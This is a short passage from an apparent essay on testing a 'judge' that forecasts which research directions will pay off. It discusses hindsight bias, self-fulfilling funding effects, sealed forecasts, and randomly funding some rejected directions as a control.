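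Hindsight is the more serious problem for tests that researchers could run today, because those tests would rely on past directions. The effect on funding becomes more serious once people trust a judge. Sealed forecasts would deal with both problems in a first trial, because they would be made before the results were known and funders wouldn't see them until afterwards.

To tell whether the judge's forecasts are accurate or self-fulfilling, a laboratory that uses them would have to keep funding some randomly chosen directions that the judge advises against. In the example with ten directions, funding one of the five rejected ones would show that it also gains 10 points, but would increase the budget by one-fifth. Real results are noisier, so the laboratory would need several such cases.
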